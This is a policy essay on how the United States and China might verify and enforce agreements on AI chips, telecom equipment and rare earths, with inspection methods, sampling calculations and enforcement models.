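Some technologies are much easier to inspect safely than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares them by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and each visit exposes more unrelated military and commercial secrets when the technology is widely used.

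| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties that relied on spying instead of inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: no treaties limiting them |

The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States wanted to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as part of a missile freeze, because the Soviets used the same rockets for missiles and space launches. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the first missile limits followed in 1972. With satellites, the distinction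 became harder to draw. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to disable it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe's 24 cases are all weapons or the vehicles that carry them. They left out communications equipment and components such as microprocessors, so applying the tests to phone networks or chips goes beyond their evidence. They expect most of the excluded technologies to fall in the bottom right corner, but they don't count the lack of treaties on those technologies as support for their theory, because states have had little to gain from mutual limits on them.

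**AI chips** do badly on both tests if the rule concerns their use. Military and civilian work look alike from outside, and a commercial data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of customers. A rule about location does better, because an inspector can count 1,000 H200s in a hospital's data centre without learning what they compute. But it provides less assurance, because the army could use the chips remotely. Verification tools for AI might eventually provide more, but for now the inspections that reveal the least address only part of the American concern.

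**Telecom equipment** also does badly, because a software update can turn a harmless base station into a listening device, and networks carry everybody's traffic. But a country worried about foreign equipment can examine it at home, so the inspection reveals more about the maker's trade secrets than about its country's military. In Britain, a centre that opened in 2010 evaluated Huawei's products each year, under a board that included British officials, telecom executives and a Huawei representative. The centre's public reports described serious defects in Huawei's software engineering. Yet a government can have a workable inspection system and still decide on other grounds. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G network in July 2020, and *How to construct a new global order* (Rodrik and Walt, 2024) attributes the ban to pressure from the Trump administration and not directly to the centre's work.

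With **rare earths**, the roles would be reversed and China would do the inspecting. The metals go into cars, electronics and weapons, and an inspector can't tell their final use from the metals alone. Finished magnets are somewhat easier to trace because manufacturers often make them to a customer's specification. A Chinese official checking that a shipment stayed at a car plant would learn about the plant's production. If the same supplier also served a missile maker, Washington would object to the visit for much the same reason that Beijing objects to American inspectors. Limiting the deal to plants with no military customers would reduce that risk but exclude some firms that need the magnets.

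### Sorting the disputes before bargaining

Rodrik, an economist, and Walt, a political scientist, propose that rivals begin by agreeing on how to sort their disputes. They need not agree in advance on where any particular dispute belongs. As a negotiating procedure, the four categories work roughly like this:

1. If both governments consider an action illegitimate, they prohibit it. Besides armed conquest, this could cover policies that benefit one country only because they harm another.
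2. If they disagree, they look for a trade in which one side changes its policy and the other gives something in return.
3. If no trade is available, each acts alone, but its response must match the harm it faces. It may not set out to punish or weaken the rival, or retaliate in an unrelated field.
4. If the policy seriously affects other countries, those countries join the talks.

The chip controls show how hard it is to sort policies into these categories. Rodrik and Walt place the Biden administration's controls in the first category because they believe the aim was to keep China as far behind as possible. Washington would presumably choose the third and cite China's military. Huawei is a little easier to classify because they divide the problem by territory, as the IPS Journal essay did, and only the ban at home fits the third category. They also regard China's earlier limits on rare-earth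 exports as a clear case for prohibition. In *Governing the Interface of U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2021), the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer notes that China complied after losing two WTO cases over its limits on rare earths and other raw materials. Classification had some effect in those cases because both sides accepted the WTO's authority to decide them.

Because the scheme has no judge, it depends heavily on governments' motives, and governments rarely admit to bad ones. Rodrik and Walt concede that the scheme may not restrain governments, but hope that having to explain their choices will embarrass them out of the worst policies. An American negotiator would at least have to name the harm that a chip sale would cause, which would help in drafting the rule. Rodrik and Walt also rule out the pursuit of global primacy from the start. That may be the hardest part for Washington to accept,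 given Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead.

### Trading unlike concessions, and in what order

Identical promises, such as each government opening ten data centres or lifting one ban, could avoid arguments about categories but would burden the two countries unequally. Former officials and experts from both countries rejected that approach in a consensus document from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2020). China has the largest or second-largest market for most technology products, they noted, while American firms control many core technologies, including chipmaking tools. They warned that relying only on reciprocity would add restrictions on both sides and drive the two digital economies further apart.

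One proposal is to tailor agreements to each country's concerns. For example, Chinese internet companies could keep their access to the American market if China stopped requiring American cloud providers to work through local partners. Exchanging chips for magnets follows the same logic. Fearon's model gives another reason for linking issues in this way. A lopsided agreement is harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms has more reason to break it, and a concession in another field can restore the balance.

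If a deal ties chips to magnets, a quarrel over forty missing chips could shut down a car plant by cutting off its magnets. Rodrik and Walt allow concessions from different fields but forbid retaliation in an unrelated one, and such a deal makes the two harder to tell apart. The safest solution is probably to write down which shipments a government may suspend for each breach. The draft clause on chips lets the other side suspend "something of equal value" without specifying what that is, which could lead to a second dispute.

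The 2020 group recommended first negotiating one or two agreements on matters such as scientific cooperation, data flows or chips solely for civilian use. The chip agreement would include on-site monitoring. Broader talks on the semiconductor industry and on the limits of national security would take longer. The group set aside three disputes that involve core interests: open access for American internet platforms in China, sales of controlled technology to military users, and unlimited access for Chinese telecom companies to American technology.

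The group also worried that a government could follow the terms of a deal but defeat its purpose in other ways. The held-up H200 imports show how easily this could happen.

Starting with the easy parts of an agreement has a mixed record. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests and could not agree on inspections, so they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. That treaty has lasted, but a full ban did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force. Once an easy agreement has relieved public pressure, governments may lose interest in the difficult one.

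Timing may matter as much as order. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a new book that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible. Negotiators might therefore benefit from having a draft agreement ready before such an opportunity arises.

### The 2026 argument over AI talks

People who follow US-China relations disagree about whether the two governments can agree on limits for AI itself or should settle for talking. Those who want mutual limits argue that slowing down alone is too risky for either country, so only a rule that binds both would let either be careful. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed common red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The closest the two presidents have come to such limits is the understanding on military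 AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

Others think dialogue is all that either government will accept. Kratsios's objection to "global governance" and the modest results of the September summit suggest they may be right. This roughly fits Fearon's theory, which predicts that governments that doubt they could monitor an agreement will discuss how monitoring might work, sign vague statements for political reasons or not bargain at all. The dialogue could still be worthwhile if the experts use it to work out what an inspector could safely see.

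Triolo and Qian propose something between the two. Their Board of Technology Stability would be a permanent body under cabinet-level leaders, and the Treasury secretary would be a natural choice on the American side. A senior technical expert would connect specialists with decision-makers. The board would review export controls, deal with supply chains, AI and biological risks, and run a standing dialogue. For rare earths and other critical minerals, it could arrange mutual promises of civilian use, faster licences for trusted companies and licences lasting several years. These are sensible first bargains because they need little intrusive inspection.

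However, the proposal is flawed because it would have a joint US–China body do work that a government normally does in private, such as coordinating American agencies and deciding which capabilities to keep from China. American officials could hardly plan those controls with their Chinese counterparts in the room. Two national offices linked by a joint committee would make more sense. Triolo and Qian hoped that the next Trump–Xi meeting would launch the board. The September summit produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel, which cover only part of the board's proposed work.

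Many in China suspect that American talk of AI safety is a cover for containment. When officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The suspicion has some basis. Rodrik and Walt, both at Harvard, also think the chip controls aimed to hold China back, and a limit that froze AI at today's level would preserve whatever lead the United States has. Inspections would add to the worry by raising fears of spying. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev once told an American envoy that inspectors would no more ignore secrets than a mouse would ignore cheese. The suspicion can also be convenient for Beijing, which has its own reasons to avoid limits while its chip industry catches up.

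Washington could answer the suspicion by proposing limits that require it to give something up, applying them to its own laboratories and keeping them separate from the chip controls. It would then have to let someone acting for China into the data centres where American companies train their best models. American officials balked at a similar prospect in the 1980s, when they realised that their plan for inspections anywhere and at any time would also apply to the United States.

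## Checking whether each side complies

Suppose both governments have signed the draft clause on AI chips and the Shanghai hospital has its 1,000 H200s. American officials could read the hospital's list of serial numbers, photograph the building by satellite, visit it, or attach equipment that records what the chips do. More intrusive checks generally give better evidence but expose more information, and some of the most useful ones don't fully work yet.

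*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access from the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about hardware. A government can withdraw its approval just when its rival most wants to inspect, and China has in effect done this to American inspectors before.

### Checks from a distance

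The least intrusive check is a declaration. The hospital lists the chips it holds, the seller lists the chips it delivered, and an official compares the two lists. If Nvidia lists 1,000 chips and the hospital lists 960, forty are unaccounted for. But the hospital could sell forty chips and keep their serial numbers on its list, and a chip that came through an unrecorded dealer would appear on neither list. Declarations expose customer lists and purchasing plans, which companies try to keep private but which seldom contain military information.

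Governments already use declarations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers. It also exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements from a new licence requirement in five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. Such records are a starting point for other checks. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification.

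Intelligence agencies and satellites can monitor a country without its help. An H200 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so 100,000 need about 150 megawatts. That much power requires substations and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. The hospital's 1,000 chips need only 1.5 megawatts, which would hardly stand out at a large hospital. A photograph can't show who is using the chips, either. Intercepted messages or an informant might, but a government that accuses the hospital on such evidence has to reveal its source or ask others to trust it. These methods are mature, but no public record shows how well they find hidden AI work.

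Laboratory tests require access to the product but not to the buyer's premises. The tests that Washington requires for each H200 shipment identify the chip, which laboratories can already do reliably. Finding a hidden function is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, lists how to confirm that a scanned chip matches its design files among the unsolved problems. Such a test would also expose the maker's most valuable trade secrets.

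### End-use checks in China

In an end-use check, an official inspects the goods in person. The visit can show that the goods are there that day and apparently in civilian use, but not where they will be next month or what a computer has been running. The host has to let the official see some rooms and paperwork. The method is old. In 2000, the Commerce Department announced its hundredth check in China, and most of those checks were on high-performance computers.

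In April 2004, after a long dispute, the American and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on how to conduct these visits. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) describes set procedures and a way to consult when problems arise, and presents the deal as a way to increase high-technology exports. China's commerce ministry schedules each visit, and its officials accompany the American export control officer who conducts it. In October 2004, American officials said the visits were on schedule and had revealed no diversion. The agreement is probably the closest the two countries have come to a negotiated inspection rule, although only the United States conducts inspections under it.

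*House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024), a summary of a congressional report, states that every American check in China needs Chinese approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, American officers have up to five years. If a data centre in China runs a chip for five years, officers can check it only during about the first tenth of its working life.

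From the start, the US Commerce Department made few visits to check on exported goods. *Export Controls* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the department had approved 26,340 licences for dual-use goods in three years. More than a quarter were for countries of concern such as China, India and Russia, and the department had checked few of those after shipment.

China's ministry schedules the visits, so it can stop them without formally refusing any. Kevin Kurland, then a senior export enforcement official, told a Senate subcommittee that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022 (*Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, 2024).

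Washington responded by setting a deadline for checks and a penalty for missing it. If a government does not enable a check within 60 days of a request, the Commerce Department may put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply a company on that list, and must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. After another 60 days without a successful check, the department may move the company to the Entity List, where suppliers need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organisations on the day the policy began, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory and several universities. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period started that day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified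 and Entity Lists*.

Checks resumed quickly, with American officers completing more than 90 in the next seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Kurland put the total for the first year at over 130 and credited the policy. The threat was probably the main reason for the increase. China was also lifting its pandemic restrictions that winter, which must have made visits easier, but the department had already noticed more cooperation by December 2022, when the restrictions were only starting to ease. In Beijing in August 2023, the American commerce secretary set out expectations for the checks, and the two sides committed to talk more, including through a working group on export enforcement, as Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023) reported.

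Some of the failures since then have been American. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks made after shipment to China and Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks after shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
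| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

There is roughly one check for every 14,600 exports. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are harmless and officials pick suspicious ones to check. The entries for 2021 and 2022 seem to contradict Kurland because they include Hong Kong and checks that officials selected but never carried out.

Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the bureau's computer system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases officials had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. The system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, and managers learned of the problem from the auditors.

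### Locating chips and inspecting data centres

A chip could also report its own position. Servers in known places send it a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the servers time the exchange. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Shanghai gets a reply within 6 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 1,800 kilometres, so the chip is within 900 kilometres. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 3,700 kilometres away, would need at least about 25 milliseconds to reply.

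Timing a chip's replies can show that it is still in eastern China, but can't distinguish a hospital from an army laboratory across the street. It also can't prove that a chip has left, because a slow network can delay the reply. The method is attractive because it reveals very little else about the owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the chip's secret key as the weak point, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They expect the method to need new chips or an added processor, with better protection against tampering.

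A simpler version may already be usable. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, though a buyer with something to hide would presumably not install it. Beijing may object to a compulsory version. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, which Nvidia denied.

Inspecting the data centre itself is the most intrusive check, because it shows inspectors the site's layout, its equipment and some of its security. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. This needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

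Counting doesn't help enforce the draft clause's ban on military users. Without special tools, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

Privacy-preserving computation could help. According to Lawfare, one party runs an agreed program on its own private data, and the other sees only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. The hospital could use this as a software information barrier, running a program that compares its login records with the agreed list of military suppliers and reports only whether any name matches. Recent Nvidia chips already support a limited form of privacy-preserving computation, called confidential computing, which the Oxford group considers adequate for low-sensitivity computations.

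The hospital could still feed the program incomplete records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) address this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* by putting a recording device, called a network tap, on every data cable between the computers and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and does not reveal the data. Months later, an auditor can pick a fingerprint and require the hospital to send the matching data to a secure facility for analysis. The hospital can't substitute a cleaner version, because the fingerprint would not match. The method depends on the taps covering every cable and on having someone both sides trust to check the taps.

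*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from a time-limited system audit to continuous monitoring that can withstand deliberate deception. The top level would include short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, but the paper describes it as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A rival state is harder to audit than a company because it can order its own police and engineers to help deceive inspectors.

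### Combining the checks

Because every verification method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose using several that fail for different reasons. They start from four questions. Did the declared AI work happen as the operator claims? Do the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires? Does the declared work account for all the computing in known data centres? Are there hidden data centres? Each of their six layers of verification is meant to provide a largely independent answer.

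| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Both sides must trust whoever made the chips | Some features are common, but hard security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and look for undeclared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research, though some versions would fit existing chips |
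| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did | Checking the declared work probably needs a separate trusted cluster | Needs research, though it would fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Ready to implement |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie | Simple, with precedents |
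| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Adversarial, and hard for outsiders to confirm | In use |

The sensor layer works like an audit of a company's accounts. The hospital's 1,000 chips can provide 720,000 chip-hours in a thirty-day month. Suppose the hospital declares 500,000 chip-hours of X-ray analysis, and inspectors confirm a sample by rerunning it on trusted machines. If they estimate from the power meters that the chips were busy for 650,000 chip-hours, 150,000 are unexplained, as if about 208 chips had spent the whole month on something else. The estimate is rough because a badly written program can use a lot of power and achieve little. Baker and colleagues list better models of how workload relates to power use among the open problems.

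The scheme was designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It would suit the clause's full annual allowance of about 200,000 H200s if a few large data centres held them, but a hospital with 1,000 chips is too small for it.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 24 November, has both Chinese and Western authors. It divides the methods into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Oversight relies on people who examine sites and records or question staff. Proof relies on evidence that an outsider can test mathematically, such as the result of an agreed program. Infrastructure relies on equipment in or around the data centre, such as taps and secure chips. These categories fit the checks above fairly well, but they overlap, since a network tap is infrastructure that produces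 material for a proof.

The proof-based approach has also drawn interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of what AI systems do, and notes that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

Judgements of how ready verification methods are differ less than they first appear to. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, but that states with the political will could probably verify many agreements very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues similarly expect the methods based on people to provide some assurance with little preparation, but think a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances.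 The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is a little more optimistic, concluding in July 2025 that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Shih and colleagues say only that maturity varies and that the methods need more research and testing.

The two governments could therefore start counting chips under the draft clause almost at once, but they could not yet reliably check who uses them.

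Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects in 2026 that use some of the technical methods on real hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that records network traffic and recomputes some of the work to check whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures. That makes Lucid's test more informative, since a system that works with a cooperative operator may fail against a dishonest one.

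Both accounts come from people who build the technology, and neither project has American and Chinese inspectors checking each other's machines. A joint trial on a small, unimportant cluster would be a natural next step. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### How many chips to count

Inspectors will seldom have time to examine every chip, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Let f be the share of chips that are missing and n the number of serial numbers an inspector picks at random from the declared list. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of leading to a chip that is present. The chance that all n do so is about (1 − f)ⁿ, which gives:

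chance of finding at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share missing | Chips checked | Chance of finding at least one missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 75 | 95% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3 ÷ f random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, where f is the fraction missing. If 1 per cent are missing, that means about 300 checks, whether the stock is 20,000 chips or 200,000. The chance is slightly higher in a small stock. If ten of the hospital's 1,000 chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

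A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. One per cent of 200,000 chips is 2,000, and 0.1 per cent is 200. Before they choose the sample, the inspectors therefore have to decide how large a loss they need to catch.

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses at random from the whole stock, that nobody can move chips between sites during the count, and that the inspector always recognises a missing chip. If a false label would fool the inspector half the time, the sample has to double. It matters even more whether the missing chips are concentrated at one site. Suppose forty data centres hold 5,000 chips each and the 2,000 missing chips all came from one of them. An inspector who counts every chip at eight randomly chosen sites has only a 20 per cent chance of finding the shortfall.

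One missing chip doesn't prove a breach, because the draft clause allows each site to lose up to 1 per cent of its chips a year. If one chip in a sample of 300 is missing, the true share missing could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2 per cent, so the sensible response is to count every chip at the site.

Sampling declared sites cannot find an undeclared one, however large the sample, because inspectors draw serial numbers from a list of declared chips. They could confirm every one of 200,000 declared H200s while another 50,000 ran somewhere else. A count would reveal chips missing from declared sites, but not extra chips that came through an unrecorded dealer or from a Chinese factory.

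Network taps can't detect undeclared computing because they record only the data centres that have them, and Cankaya and colleagues exclude it from their method. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the few factories able to make them, so that inspectors could compare the total produced with the total declared. The US government could get much of this information for Nvidia's chips from the company and its suppliers. For Huawei's chips, it would need Chinese production records, which China has so far not offered. That leaves intelligence and whistleblowers, whose chance of success nobody can calculate in the same way.

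### False alarms and unclear results

Honest operators will sometimes fail checks. Chips break, clerks mistype serial numbers, and the same AI model can give slightly different answers when it runs twice, because the computer may do the calculations in a different order and round differently. An inspector who reruns a hospital's computations therefore has to allow some mismatch. Allowing more makes it less likely that honest hospitals will be accused, but it also makes cheating easier.

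Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose inspectors check 200 sites, of which two are cheating. Their test catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. On average it flags 1.8 cheats and 9.9 honest sites, so only about 15 per cent of the accusations are right. If the inspectors apply a second, independent test of the same quality to the flagged sites, about 1.6 cheats and 0.5 honest sites remain flagged, and 77 per cent of the accusations are right.

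This is a strong argument for using several layers, but only if the second test's errors have different causes from the first's. If a repair backlog makes both the chip count and the power readings look odd, having both results adds little to having one. The second test also clears a tenth of the cheats that the first one caught.

Frequent false alarms may also lead inspectors to ignore real ones. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording data centre traffic and testing random samples of it on isolated machines. A commenter on the LessWrong version worried that automated inspectors would flag so many harmless events that a cheat could persuade the verifiers to disregard the alarms. The inspectors could reduce this risk by measuring the false-alarm rate in trials before the agreement starts, so that neither government can later make up a rate that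 suits it.

American officials usefully record doubt in end-use checks by rating each one favourable, unfavourable or unverified. Unfavourable means that there are signs of a violation. Unverified means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer was not at the listed address or could not produce the goods, or because its government never scheduled the visit. Only some of these reasons suggest diversion. When the bureau added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List in October 2022, it also removed nine others after confirming that they were legitimate.

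The 2022 policy treats a company and its government almost as one party. The rule explicitly allows a company to be put on the Entity List because of circumstances outside its control. This was effective in getting Beijing to schedule visits, but it makes a listing poor evidence that the company did anything wrong.

A negotiated rule could require separate findings on whether the chips are where they should be and whether the host allowed the inspection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation in its own right. If the Shanghai hospital opened every room but could not find forty chips, the inspectors would report a shortage and leave the cause open. If officials turned the inspectors away, the host would breach the inspection terms even if all 1,000 chips were inside.

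## Responding when a side breaks the rule

Once inspectors report that the Shanghai hospital cannot find forty of its chips, the United States has to decide how to respond. In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained that designers of arms agreements gave this step too little thought. His *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", appeared while the nuclear powers were discussing a test ban and arguing mostly about how to detect secret tests. Iklé argued that a government may cheat even if it expects to get caught, as long as it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). In the earlier model, cheating is worthwhile whenever the gain G exceeds p × L, so even perfect inspection, which raises p to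 1, does not deter cheating if the loss L is zero.

Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, divided the possible consequences into four: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that existed before the agreement, and military measures that go further. He doubted all but the last. He argued that people around the world soon forget a violation, and that the injured government may have larger plans it does not want to spoil over a violation it can no longer undo. He also argued that economic and political sanctions frighten cautious governments more than reckless ones.

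Restoring the old situation is also a weak threat, because a cheat who gets caught ends up no worse off than before. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If Washington responds to forty missing chips by sending forty fewer next year, China ends up with the number it would have had anyway, and an army laboratory may have some of them. If nobody had noticed, China would have been forty ahead.

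Iklé wanted a response that left the violator worse off than if it had complied. He admitted that this would require a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which would have to spend more on defence and accept a higher risk of an arms race. The other side will believe the threat only if it expects the injured country to make both sacrifices.

Forty years later, Roberts found the record somewhat better than Iklé had feared. The United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, which it would hardly have done if cheating had made them all worthless. But he saw two problems that Iklé had largely missed. Many allies no longer trusted American evidence of violations, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to prove that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons. Countries that a violation does not threaten also have little reason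 to help punish it. Washington could face both problems if it asked the Netherlands to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China because of a count in a Shanghai hospital.

### When an expected response is enough

Game theory gives a condition under which the expected response makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose two governments each choose whether to comply or cheat in every period, such as a quarter of a year. While both comply, each receives R per period. A government that cheats receives a larger amount, T, per period until the other responds, which takes k periods. The agreement then ends, and each receives P per period, which is less than R. Each government values a payoff in the next period at a fraction d of the same payoff now.

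Complying forever is worth R ÷ (1 − d). Cheating is worth T for k periods and P from then on, or:

[T × (1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ] ÷ (1 − d)

Compliance is at least as good as cheating when:

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, the right side is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

| Periods before the response (k) | Smallest d that keeps a government honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
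| 8 | 0.92 |

A leader who values each quarter's payoffs at 0.8 times those of the quarter before would comply if the other side took three quarters to respond, but cheat if it took four. An agreement is self-enforcing when each side keeps it because the other's likely response would make cheating unprofitable. Such an agreement needs no court or police, so it suits two countries that would not accept outside enforcement.

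The model leaves out a lot, including mistaken accusations. It assumes that a side responds only to real cheating and that the response is permanent. If each quarterly check has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending the agreement, the agreement has a 64 per cent chance of collapsing within five years even if nobody cheats.

A temporary penalty does less damage when the accusation is wrong, but it also deters less. With the same payoffs and a response after one period, suspending the deal for a single period is enough only if the government values the future as highly as the present. A two-period suspension works if d is at least 0.62, and a three-period one if d is at least 0.54. A fairly short penalty therefore provides most of the deterrence of a permanent breakdown, provided that it starts quickly.

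The model also assumes that the injured side will carry out its threat. But that side loses R − P in every later period if it ends the agreement, so both governments may prefer to overlook the cheating and keep the agreement. If a side expects this, the threat won't deter it from cheating.

The payoffs will also change over time. As Chinese firms learn to make better chips, losing access to American ones hurts less, which raises P for China. If P rose from 1 to 2.5, the right side of the condition would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and a response that used to deter violations might no longer do so. The American threat to withhold chips is therefore probably strongest in the first years of an agreement.

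Finally, the model represents each country as a single decision-maker. If a hospital manager sold the forty chips to pay off a debt, a threat against Beijing would work only if it led Beijing to watch its hospitals more closely.

### The available penalties

**Consultation** is the easiest response, and either government can demand it, but the accused can prolong the talks. The missile treaties of 1972 came with a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance in private. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where one of those treaties prohibited it. Moscow insisted it was for tracking objects in space. The argument lasted until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation and his government agreed to dismantle the radar. Meanwhile, the United States had signed the 1987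 missile treaty with the same government, much as Iklé would have expected from an injured party with larger plans. The United States got the result it wanted, but after six years. A deadline for consultation would shorten k.

**Proportionate suspension** means withholding something roughly equal to the harm. Each side can use it as long as it supplies something the other wants. It limits escalation, but a penalty equal to the harm deters cheating only if every cheat gets caught. At the mainland price of about six million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, forty missing chips are worth about 30 million yuan. If inspectors discover half of all such losses, the penalty must be at least 60 million yuan for the expected loss to match the gain. Rodrik and Walt's principle that a response should match the harm would therefore leave cheating profitable. The agreement could fix a multiple in advance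 so that doubling the penalty would not look like an escalation.

**Expiry dates** end an agreement automatically unless both governments renew it. Neither has to prove a breach, so this suits cases where the evidence is secret or unclear. But expiry also hurts a side that has complied, and firms will not build a factory around a permission that may lapse in two months. Governments can also renew out of habit. Snapback works in a similar way, with suspended penalties returning automatically unless the parties agree otherwise. The United Nations restored sanctions on Iran this way in September 2025.

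**Deposits in escrow** are sums the buyer leaves with a bank, which pays them to the injured side after a breach. Their great advantage is that the injured government can impose the penalty without giving up any trade. A deposit covering the 60 million yuan above would be more than a quarter of what the hospital might have paid for all 1,000 chips, assuming $30,000 each. That might deter a dishonest manager, but an army willing to pay more than the market price would accept losing the deposit.

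The bank's own government can also interfere. In 2023 the United States let $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil money move to accounts in Qatar, for humanitarian purchases only. A few weeks later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said Iran would not be able to use the money for the time being. Beijing would presumably want a holder that Washington could not pressure.

**Withdrawing service or supply** is one of the few penalties that affect technology already delivered. Equipment makers carry it out, usually on their government's orders. In October 2022, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory after new US export controls. The company kept operating and turned to Chinese equipment where it could. An Nvidia H200 chip would likewise keep working for a long time without software updates. A remote off switch would be much more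 effective, but China has summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors and would probably not let in chips that openly had such a switch. Cutting off magnet supplies works faster because car factories hold limited stocks, but each cut gives customers a reason to find another supplier.

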